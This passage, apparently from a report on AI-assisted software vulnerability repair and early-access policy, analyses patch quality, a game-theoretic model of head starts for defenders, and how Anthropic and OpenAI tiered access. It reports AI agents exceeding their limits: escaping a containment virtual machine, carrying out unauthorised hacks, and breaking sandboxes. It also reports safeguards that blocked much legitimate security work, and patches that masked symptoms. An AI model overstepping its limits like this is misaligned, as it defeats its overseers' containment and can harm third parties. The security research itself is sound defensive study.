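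Several of the wrong patches hid the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent would cap the number of repetitions without correcting the condition that should have ended the loop. Another patch made an image library draw the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and one stopped a crash by removing the line that released memory, so the program gradually used more and more memory. Running the models cost about $340 for the whole experiment, while the manual review took two person-weeks.

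Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but research from 2026 still finds many. *CodeMechanic* (2026) tested a repair system whose patches stopped the crash in 51 cases. Only 34 of those patches preserved the program's intended behavior, and 17 were equivalent to the developers' own repair. *P2Patch* (2026) used an AI attacker to look for ways around patches that a repair system had already accepted. Across 101 known flaws, the attacker succeeded in 41% of runs.

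The *P2Patch* system feeds each successful attack back into the repair, so the next patch has to stop that attack too. On two sets of attacks that the system had not seen, this raised the scores from 0.78 to 0.85 and from 0.42 to 0.63, compared with a single repair attempt. More attacks give better evidence that a patch works, but they cannot prove it correct, since there may always be an untried input. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable, but too laborious for the number of flaws now waiting.

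### What automated repair has achieved

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, lasted about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. It also reports that they found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11, but Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

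DARPA's average cost of about $152 per task is for any one success, which could be a triggering input, a patch, a correct verdict on somebody else's report or a combination of these, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. It is therefore not the cost of a repaired flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total and patched 54 flaws, planted and real, which comes to roughly $6,600 per flaw for finding and fixing together. One system working alone should cost less, because that total covers seven teams searching the same programs. Even $6,600 seems low for a serious flaw in software that millions of people use.

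The systems differed greatly in reliability. Zhang and colleagues judged 84% of the patches from the winner, Team Atlanta, to be correct, and 79% of those from second-placed Trail of Bits. For two other teams, the figures were 32% and 23%, mainly because their systems submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two programs. The second- and third-placed systems also stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues think a system that applied only basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

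Outside the competition, Google had contributed 72 CodeMender fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, after six months of work. Human researchers reviewed each fix before submitting it. Since July 2026, Google has also attached CodeMender patches to reports from OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that these patches cover only memory-safety flaws in C and C++, and that Google's engineers still review them during the trial phase.

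Anthropic sells companies a comparable tool for their own code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), the model scans the code, checks each finding separately, attaches a confidence rating and drafts instructions for a patch. The customer's team still reviews and approves each patch. Anthropic reports that several teams went from a scan to an applied patch in one sitting, where they used to spend days passing messages between security staff and programmers. This is plausible for a company that owns the code and can decide what to change, but Anthropic gives no number of fixes and chose which customers to quote.

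### The people who have to accept the patch

Many important open-source projects depend on a few people, often volunteers. A maintainer who accepts a patch takes responsibility for that code, perhaps for years, and so has to understand it even if AI wrote it in minutes. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI-written patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. Some projects no longer accept AI-written code, and Google says it doesn't send any to those projects.

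Anthropic's own vulnerability reports have added to maintainers' workload. In its May update, Anthropic said that several maintainers were severely short of time, and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That average can only include flaws already patched, and as of 22 May, 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws had been patched, according to Anthropic's public tally as relayed by Openwall (2026). The average will rise if the remaining flaws take longer to patch.

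Maintainers can fix flaws very quickly under good conditions. When Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Trail of Bits had already confirmed the flaws and discarded the false alarms, and the project had people available who knew the code.

OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet in June 2026. A security engineer asks a project's maintainers what help they want, then spends a full week on the project, writing patches and tests as well as reports. The maintainers decide which patches to use, and they get access to OpenAI's tools. In its first week, the scheme covered 19 projects, and the engineers publicly submitted 64 proposed changes to them. Maintainers had merged 37 of these by the time the work was described.

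By early November Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and listed 1,376 of them (67%) as still waiting for a patch. Maintainers had accepted 472 of the other 679 patches and were still considering 207. Far more issues were therefore waiting for a patch than for a maintainer's approval, even though the engineers had some of the best models available. Some of the waiting issues may be recent or minor, and the tally does not separate these from serious flaws. Even so, the backlog suggests that careful repair takes much more human time than the 45-minute average from the AI Cyber Challenge implies.

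### Shipping and installing

When a library such as FFmpeg gets a patch, the makers of products that contain it have to retest those products before they pass the patch on. A browser can install an update automatically overnight, but an organisation that runs thousands of machines usually tests an update before installing it everywhere, because a bad update can bring those machines down.

AI-driven discovery adds to this work. Microsoft's monthly update for July 2026 covered 622 vulnerabilities, plus another 427 in the browser code that Microsoft shares with Google (Ullrich, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*). One update can fix many flaws, so administrators don't have to install 622 separate patches, but they do have to decide which systems can't wait for the usual tests. AI can help them find the affected machines and write the tests, though whoever is accountable for the result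 will normally want to make that decision themselves.

Hospitals and factories can't patch as quickly. A hospital needs to know that a scanner or an infusion pump still works correctly after an update, and it may need the manufacturer's approval before changing anything. A factory may have to wait until a production line stops for maintenance to update the computers that control it. Some devices never get a patch because the manufacturer has closed, no longer supports them, or built them without any way to receive updates.

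Recent modelling has used a mean remediation time of about 63 days. A mean can give too comfortable a picture, because the slow cases matter most to an attacker. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of early access, assumes that the time a defender needs to deploy protection follows an exponential distribution. With a mean of 63 days, the share of systems still unprotected after $t$ days would then be

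$$e^{-t/63}$$

Half the systems would be safe after 44 days, but 24% would still be exposed after 90 days and about 6% after 180. Devices that cannot receive updates would add to the number exposed, because the average remediation time only counts systems that get fixed.

### What a patch tells an attacker

Users who have not installed a patch may be in more danger after its release than before, because attackers can use patch diffing to see which lines changed. If the patch adds a check on the length of a piece of data, for instance, the old version probably mishandles data that is too long. The attacker still has to work out how to get such data into the program and how to exploit the resulting error. Mythos Preview has done both for some patched flaws.

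Disclosure rules only partly protect against this. According to Anthropic's update, when a flaw is patched before the 90-day deadline, the finder by convention waits about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. But in an open-source project, the changed code is normally public as soon as the maintainers merge it, and a capable model may be able to work out the withheld details from it.

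An incomplete patch is worse, because it shows attackers where to look for a flaw that still exists. If they find a way around the patch, as the attacker in *P2Patch* often did, they can attack even users who updated promptly. A patch can also help attackers find similar flaws in other programs. In one day, Trail of Bits built a system that searches other programs for flaws like those in old CVEs. It found new flaws with few false alarms, and an attacker could build something similar.

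How quickly attackers do this in practice is less certain. Mythos Preview's results make the fall to hours that Landolt and colleagues report believable for some flaws. But attackers still have to put an exploit that works in a laboratory to use, and many will wait until somebody else publishes a method or sells them a tool. On the other hand, a skilled group can use an exploit for weeks before anyone notices, so the first known attack may come well after the first real one. Even a small number of attackers able to work within hours would be faster than almost any organisation that tests updates before installing them.

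### Attempts to coordinate the work

Developers that search open-source software with AI tend to search the same important projects. Without coordination, they may pay to find the same flaws and send maintainers several reports about each one. The US government created Gold Eagle to address this. It is a clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026 and that began work on 14 July. According to *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, its tasks are to prevent overlapping scans, confirm the flaws that scans find, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing the patches.

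The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. At the end of July, the law firm K&L Gates noted in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that the government had not explained how companies could take part, how it would keep their information confidential or how it would set priorities.

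Confidentiality matters because a list of serious, unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker. The officials who make up the clearinghouse include the director of the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. A company might reasonably want to know what the agency may do with a flaw before reporting it. A clearinghouse can spare maintainers from duplicate reports and tell them what to fix first, but it doesn't write their patches unless somebody pays for people to do that.

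Patch the Planet addresses this by lending engineers to projects. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project funded by technology companies, gives grants for security work on important open-source software. A grant can pay a maintainer who already knows the code, which may help more than a week of an outside engineer's time. A grant that pays for a new maintainer takes time to have an effect, because that person has to learn the project before others can trust their judgement on a difficult patch.

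### Protection without a patch for every flaw

Some changes protect against whole groups of flaws, including those nobody has found yet. Google had CodeMender add annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler inserts a check wherever the code might read or write past the end of a block of memory. An attacker once used such a flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner touching anything. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that flaw, and most others like it in the annotated parts, impossible to exploit. The bug would still be there, but an attacker could no longer use it to run code.

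Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language such as Rust goes further, but it is a much bigger job. The new program has to do everything the old one did, including odd behaviour that other software relies on, and translation can introduce logic errors that memory safety doesn't prevent. AI can write much of the new code, but checking that it is equivalent to the old code is difficult in the same way as checking a patch, and there is far more code to check. Either method protects users only once they install the new version.

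Developers can avoid the installation problem if they catch a flaw before users receive it. OpenAI reports that its researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and three were only days old when Google fixed them. As more projects check every change this way, fewer new flaws should reach users, but this doesn't fix old flaws in products already in use.

Isolation protects systems that nobody can patch in time. An organisation can put a vulnerable device on a separate network, or run a risky program inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that separates the program from the real one. An attacker then needs a second flaw to get out. Capable models are beginning to find such flaws too. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine meant to contain AI agents, and it got out three times. In the last escape, it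 combined three previously unknown flaws that it had found by itself. Isolation still makes an attack longer and more expensive, and it may be the only protection for a hospital scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates.

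## Why would a head start help defenders at all?

When attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, both can work faster, and it isn't obvious which side gains. The usual argument for letting defenders go first is that they have more to do. An attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender isn't finished until users have installed a patch. Landolt and colleagues modeled this argument as a mathematical game and used the game to estimate how long a laboratory should keep a new model from attackers. The estimate relies on some rough guesses, but the game is useful for seeing what the case for a head start depends on.

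### The rules of the game

The players are a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory has a new AI model and moves first by choosing a window $W$, the number of one-week rounds during which only the defender may use it. Until the window closes, the attacker has only the old model. Afterwards both sides have the new one. If $W=0$, the laboratory releases the model to everyone at once. It can also embargo the model, which leaves both sides with the old one for all 48 rounds of the game. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and the others respond as well as they can.

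The defender and the attacker then race over one, two or three flaws that neither has found yet. The defender has to find each flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack in every later round. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also get an exploit by patch diffing, even without having found the flaw.

Each round, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, the *success rate*, which depends on that side's AI model. The five success rates are for finding a flaw (the same for both sides), writing an exploit, patch diffing, writing a patch and testing it. Shipping a tested patch always works but takes a round.

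Users install a shipped patch gradually. Landolt and colleagues set the *adoption rate* $\rho$ at 0.11 per round, so that everyone has the patch after about nine rounds, in line with the average remediation time of 63 days. If the defender shipped the patch $s$ rounds ago, an attack does damage

$$d\,\bigl(1-\min(1,\rho s)\bigr)$$

where $d$, set to 1, is the damage from one attack when nobody has installed a patch.

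To solve the game, one starts at the last round and works backwards. Let $V(\theta)$ be the defender's expected result from position $\theta$, which records how far each side has got with each flaw. Then

$$V(\theta)=\max_x\,\min_y\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[R+V(\theta')\bigr]$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the defender's and the attacker's choices, which may be random, $R$ is this round's damage counted as a negative number, and $\theta'$ is the next position. The value at the start, minus a small charge for the defender's work, is the defender's welfare $u(W)$. For any window $W$, the laboratory's payoff is

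$$U(W)=u(W)-cW$$

where $c$ is what it costs the laboratory to keep the model private for one more round. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on $c$ and mostly used 0.05, a twentieth of the damage from one attack on unprotected users.

### A race with one flaw

If a step succeeds with probability $p$ in each round, it takes $1/p$ rounds on average. Suppose both sides have Mythos Preview. By Landolt and colleagues' estimates, the attacker will on average have an exploit after

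$$\frac{1}{0.31}+\frac{1}{0.26}\approx 7.1 \text{ rounds}$$

and the defender will ship a patch after

$$\frac{1}{0.31}+\frac{1}{0.31}+\frac{1}{0.37}+1\approx 10.2 \text{ rounds}$$

The attacker then has about three weeks in which nobody has a patch, followed by nine in which some users still don't.

If the laboratory holds the attacker at the level of Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes longer:

$$\frac{1}{0.22}+\frac{1}{0.14}\approx 11.7 \text{ rounds}$$

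The defender now ships the patch about a week and a half before the attacker is ready. If every step took exactly its average time, this would reduce total damage from about 7.6 units to 3.1. The benefit is smaller in the full game, partly because a lucky attacker may succeed in the first few rounds. The attacker can also turn to patch diffing once the patch is out, and at Opus 4.6's level this is slightly more likely to succeed in each round (0.17) than writing an exploit unaided (0.14).

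The same arithmetic for all five models that Landolt and colleagues rated gives these averages when both sides share a model and the attacker does not use patch diffing:

| Model both sides use | Rounds until the attacker has an exploit | Rounds until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
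| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's extra steps. But in their figures, the defender still finishes first with the two oldest models. Writing an exploit with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was so difficult that the defender's extra steps didn't matter. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the success rate for exploits rose more than sixfold, while the rates for writing and testing patches rose a little over threefold. So the attacker's advantage in this game comes from having fewer steps and from the recent jump in models' ability to write exploits. If the next model improved mainly at patching, the defender might need less of a head start.

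### What the game recommends

In the case with two flaws and a public release, the attack frequency, roughly the share of rounds with an attack, rises from 0.27 to 0.34 when both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.8 to −13.2. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place.

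The 48-round limit may explain part of this result. With GPT-4o, the defender would need about 69 rounds on average to ship patches for both flaws, so the game ends while users are still exposed and leaves out the later damage. With Mythos Preview, the game includes nearly all of the damage. A longer game would therefore probably make shared progress look better for defenders.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best early-access window with two flaws is 24 rounds, or 168 days. Compared with public release, it raises the defender's welfare by about 3.5 units and reduces the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27, so about four in five attacks still happen. A 168-day window starting with the announcement of Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 would have ended on 22 September.

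With only one flaw, the best window is 12 rounds. The difference makes sense because a defender who can take only one step per round needs about 10 rounds to ship one patch and 20 to ship two. In reality there are thousands of flaws, but also many teams working on them at once, and nobody knows how many flaws in the game would best represent that. The recommended window seems to depend on the amount of repair work per defender, so 168 days is a poor guide to any actual programme.

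Landolt and colleagues also tested whether early access remains the best choice if their success rates are somewhat wrong. For each step from one model to the next, they drew new rates at random 150 times and solved the one-flaw game again each time. Early access was optimal in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest share for Mythos Preview.

The rules nearly guarantee this result, so it isn't independent evidence that head starts work. An attacker with the newer model could always imitate one with the older model by skipping some attempts, so a longer window can never make the defender worse off. If the new model is clearly better and the penalty for delay is small enough, some window must beat an immediate public release. Early access probably lost mostly in draws where the new model came out barely better than the old one, or even worse, which would explain why it lost most often for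 the small step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The 80–95% range shows that the estimated jumps in capability are usually large enough to matter at the assumed penalty for delay.

In a sensitivity analysis, Landolt and colleagues varied the five success rates and found that those for testing and writing patches had the largest effect on both attacks and welfare. This suggests defenders should focus on these two tasks during a head start. Fast installation also matters, because patch diffing would be practically useless to the attacker if users adopted patches at a rate above about 0.45 per round, which would protect everyone within roughly 16 days.

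### Are the success rates believable?

Nobody has measured how likely a model is to turn a flaw into an exploit within a week, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, estimate the likelihood from test results and developers' reports. The model played five security experts, among them a malware analyst and a compliance officer. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the method, in which the simulated experts first give separate estimates with reasons, then revise them after reading an anonymous summary of everyone's arguments.

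When Lorenz and Fritz asked such panels to predict an AI agent's score on a security test from other agents' scores, the predictions correlated strongly with the real results (0.91 to 0.98 for the two leading models). This is good evidence that language models can estimate missing scores. Converting a score into a weekly chance of success is harder, and there is no correct answer to check the estimate against. Human experts might not do much better. In an earlier study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, two human panels estimated how much AI would help someone write malware, and their answers differed by almost 17 percentage points on average.

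The panels also tend to understate their uncertainty. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's comparisons, experts played by the same model ended up only 0.5 points apart after discussion, while the same expert played by different models still differed by 4.4 points. Landolt and colleagues report wider spreads of 2 to 8 points, but all their experts ran on GPT-5.1, so their random draws leave out differences between models, which may be the larger source of disagreement.

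One test suggests that the estimates understate the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave each model two hours per flaw. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The totals rise to 226 and 36 when they include attacks that succeeded through a flaw other than the assigned one. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded about six to ten times as often, depending on the count, but its estimated success rate for writing exploits is less than twice that of Opus 4.6 (0.26 compared with 0.14).

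These numbers aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of flaws and the other is a chance per week. But more time may not help the older model catch up. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept finding more exploits. The game treats each week as an independent chance to get an exploit, but a model that has failed on a difficult flaw may be unable to exploit it. If Opus 4.6's rate were a tenth of Mythos Preview's, an attacker limited to Opus 4.6 would need about 43 rounds on average to get an exploit, not 12. A head start would then be worth considerably more than Landolt and colleagues estimate, provided that the attacker had nothing better than Opus 4.6.

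The repair rates look too optimistic by comparison. They imply about 143 days from finding a flaw to shipping its patch with GPT-4o, and about 60 with Opus 4.6. If AI had sped up repair this much, some of the improvement should show up in vendors' records. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Repair times for Google's Chrome browser did improve somewhat, from a median of 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 in 2026. Many vendors may not have used the best models, or the delay may lie in parts of the job that AI doesn't speed up. Either way, giving a vendor a better model wouldn't by itself produce the repair times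 the game assumes.

### An attacker who waits

The defender in the game can always see how far the attacker has got with each flaw, so it can repair the most urgent one first and choose a good moment to ship a patch. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the defender too strong, but argue that the choice of release policy still holds because the protection comes from the difference in capability. This seems right about the direction of the effect, but the effect may be smaller in practice, because real defenders will spend part of any head start on flaws that no attacker would have used.

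The game also exaggerates how eager attackers are. Its attacker wants only to cause damage and pays nothing to attack, whereas a criminal group has to expect a profit before it attacks. For this reason, Landolt and colleagues treat their damage figures as an upper bound.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the attacker stays behind for exactly as long as the laboratory chooses, with nobody stealing the model and no rival releasing a comparable one. If attackers get a comparable model after $r$ rounds, the head start lasts for the shorter of $W$ and $r$, and a laboratory that has planned for 24 weeks may get only a few. At Mythos Preview's rates, a defender needs more than six rounds on average just to find a flaw and write the patch. A four-week head start would usually end before the defender had a patch to ship, although the attacker would still have lost some time. Landolt and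 colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work.

The simplified case also has only one defender, who gets the model on the first day and can repair everything. A real programme gives some defenders early access while others wait along with the attackers, so Commey measures the delay separately for each actor.

### From disclosure deadlines to head starts

Economists studied a similar timing problem long before AI labs began to withhold models. In the standard treatment, *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), a planner who acts in the public interest decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The best policy is to keep the flaw secret for a limited time, then publish it. If the flaw stayed secret permanently, the vendor could delay the patch because its customers bear much of the harm.

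Vendors seem to patch faster under pressure from disclosure. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, and from the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that immediate disclosure brings a patch forward by almost 29 days. A later version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Google Project Zero (2019) defends its 90-day disclosure deadline as an incentive to patch faster, and reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40%.

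Publication can also be partial. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the affected vendor and product and the date the deadline expires. The deadline itself stays the same (Willis, 2025).

AI has led some people to call for shorter disclosure deadlines. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* argues that anyone who finds a flaw is probably no longer the only one who knows about it, so waiting 90 days before disclosing it mostly protects attackers. That would be a strong reason if attacks were already coming faster, but *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability* found no noticeable shortening of the time between disclosure and attack. Because the median fix in its sample takes more than 90 days, a much shorter deadline would often reveal flaws that had no patch, unless vendors sped up by far more than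 the 29 days that Arora and colleagues estimated.

Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, comes closest to the situation that AI creates. In his game, a vendor's update also tells a hacker about the flaw, and users install it only if they think the protection is worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only when finding a zero-day takes the hacker little effort, because he would then have attacked anyway. Otherwise, the update may give him an attack he would never have found himself. Landolt and colleagues start from this result and conclude that, since capable models make searching easy, defenders can get a head start only from having a better model than the attacker.

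Withholding a model gives vendors time to fix undiscovered flaws as well as known ones, but unlike a disclosure deadline, it doesn't by itself put pressure on them to do so. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the defender always works as fast as it can to limit the damage. A real vendor with exclusive access to a powerful model and no fixed end date may put off repairs, which is the problem that led researchers to adopt disclosure deadlines. If so, the later weeks of a long head start would help less than the game implies. A laboratory could counter this by announcing the date of the wider release, or by continuing to set a deadline for each flaw it reports, as Anthropic does.

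The interests of whoever sets the timing also differ: the planner in the older economics serves the public, while a laboratory loses revenue for as long as it withholds a model. Even under the generous assumption that the defender's welfare counts fully in the laboratory's payoff, Landolt and colleagues warn that a laboratory may choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

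## Who gets early access, and on what terms?

The laboratory in Landolt and colleagues' game decides only how long to withhold a model. Anthropic and OpenAI also had to decide which defenders to admit and what to let them do, and in April 2026 they made nearly opposite choices. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations. OpenAI loosened the safeguards on its models for thousands of people and organisations that could prove who they were. By December the two programmes looked much more alike.

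### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the first group itself, although maintainers of open-source projects could apply for access. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The case for such a small group is that a few organisations maintain the software that nearly everyone runs. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits without using the model.

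Members could use Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source code. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in source code, examine finished programs without their source code, and carry out *penetration testing*, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to see where it fails. Anthropic said the project was meant "to put these capabilities to work for defensive purposes".

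Anthropic promised $100 million in free use. Carlini and colleagues' thousand searches over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total, so the credits would pay for at least 5,000 efforts of that size. After the credits, members would pay $25 for each million tokens the model read and $125 for each million it wrote. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The main shortage is of people who can review and ship repairs, yet the donations were worth only a twenty-fifth as much as the credits. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

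Members agreed to exchange information and best practices only "to the extent they're able", while Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days. This loose duty to share makes the programme harder to assess, though a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about a flaw it has not yet fixed. Members probably did not have to report every finding, since Anthropic's count of the flaws they found comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

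The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June came from over 15 countries, and many were in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The company looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members were at most about 0.1% of that number.

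The newcomers didn't have exclusive access to this class of model for long. On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. About a week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported. The release came nine weeks after Glasswing was announced.

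The later Fable models suggest how Anthropic got around the problem. Safeguards for a dual-use skill have to be both strong and precise, and it is easier to make them strong if they can block a lot of legitimate work. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and users get an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The safeguards later became more precise. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. If the safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic says, most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

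### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and a few organisations could become partners. In April OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. One new use was *binary reverse engineering*, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. OpenAI first gave this version to a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers.

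OpenAI wanted to admit people by objective criteria, such as identity checks, so that small organisations could qualify as well as large ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) lists this as the first of the company's three principles, alongside gradual release and support for the wider security community. In a blog post quoted in CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*, OpenAI wrote that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI also offered defenders $10 million in credits, according to AI Magazine's *GPT 5.4-Cyber & OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber Programme*, a tenth of what Anthropic had promised a much smaller group.

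In May OpenAI set out three levels of access in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anyone could use ordinary GPT-5.5. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer blocks on work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and testing patches. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help with penetration testing. That month OpenAI grouped all three with its coding tools under the name Daybreak.

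The post gives an example of how the access levels differ. A defender wants to test a repair for a critical flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, and asks for a working exploit. The flaw became public in December 2025. With ordinary GPT-5.5, either a safeguard flags the conversation, or the model declines to write the exploit and offers safer help, such as a tool that finds vulnerable versions of the software. With Trusted Access, the same model writes a small vulnerable server and an exploit that works against it, so the defender can run the test in private.

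Next, the defender asks to try the exploit on a live website by running a harmless command there. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and suggests ways for defenders to check their own systems without attacking them. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the tool and tests it on the practice server. The request doesn't show who owns the website, and a criminal could word it the same way as a tester with a contract, so at this level OpenAI has to rely on what it knows about the account holder and on monitoring.

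### Blue, Red and GPT-6 Cyber

In August OpenAI reorganised the upper levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol has two protections, a system around the model that screens requests and training that makes the model refuse some of them. Blue removes the screening. Red gives access to separate models, at that time GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do some specialised tasks better.

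OpenAI tested how often each version would respond to advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws together or getting around a login. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them and Blue to 2.0%, compared with 57.3% for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. So Blue hardly differs from the public model for this kind of work. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work, which is what OpenAI recommends it for, and it counts responses regardless of their quality.

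GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses fewer requests, but it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in another OpenAI test, where models had to find a flaw and write a report on it, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. Still, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been struggling with refusals. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to them days after it delayed GPT-6 Astra because of Astra's hacking abilities.

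The public version of Astra, which OpenAI released in September, refuses some security requests. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra trained further for security work, and OpenAI also rated it "Critical". Its first customers in November, all from Daybreak Red, included Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI planned to admit all approved Red customers over the following weeks. OpenAI says the new model solved about 50% more of the ExploitGym flaws than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

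The checks became stricter as the models improved. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use logins that resist *phishing* (tricking people into giving away their credentials). From September, every individual account in Daybreak needed a hardware security key. By default, programs can send requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. Customers can still opt out of letting OpenAI train on their use, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

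Vetting the user doesn't remove every risk, because an agent may go beyond what an honest user asked for. After OpenAI's models carried out a series of unauthorised hacks in the summer, the company included a simulation of one of the hacks in GPT-6 Cyber's training. In a test without its usual safety instructions, the new model exceeded its limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. If that rate held in practice, a team that started 10,000 runs could still expect about seven violations. OpenAI therefore also advises customers to isolate these agents from sensitive systems and the open internet.

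### Anthropic's move to tiers

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program, which was free to join and gave vetted professionals its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two under the Verification Program's name and opened Mythos 5.1 to all tiers. Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

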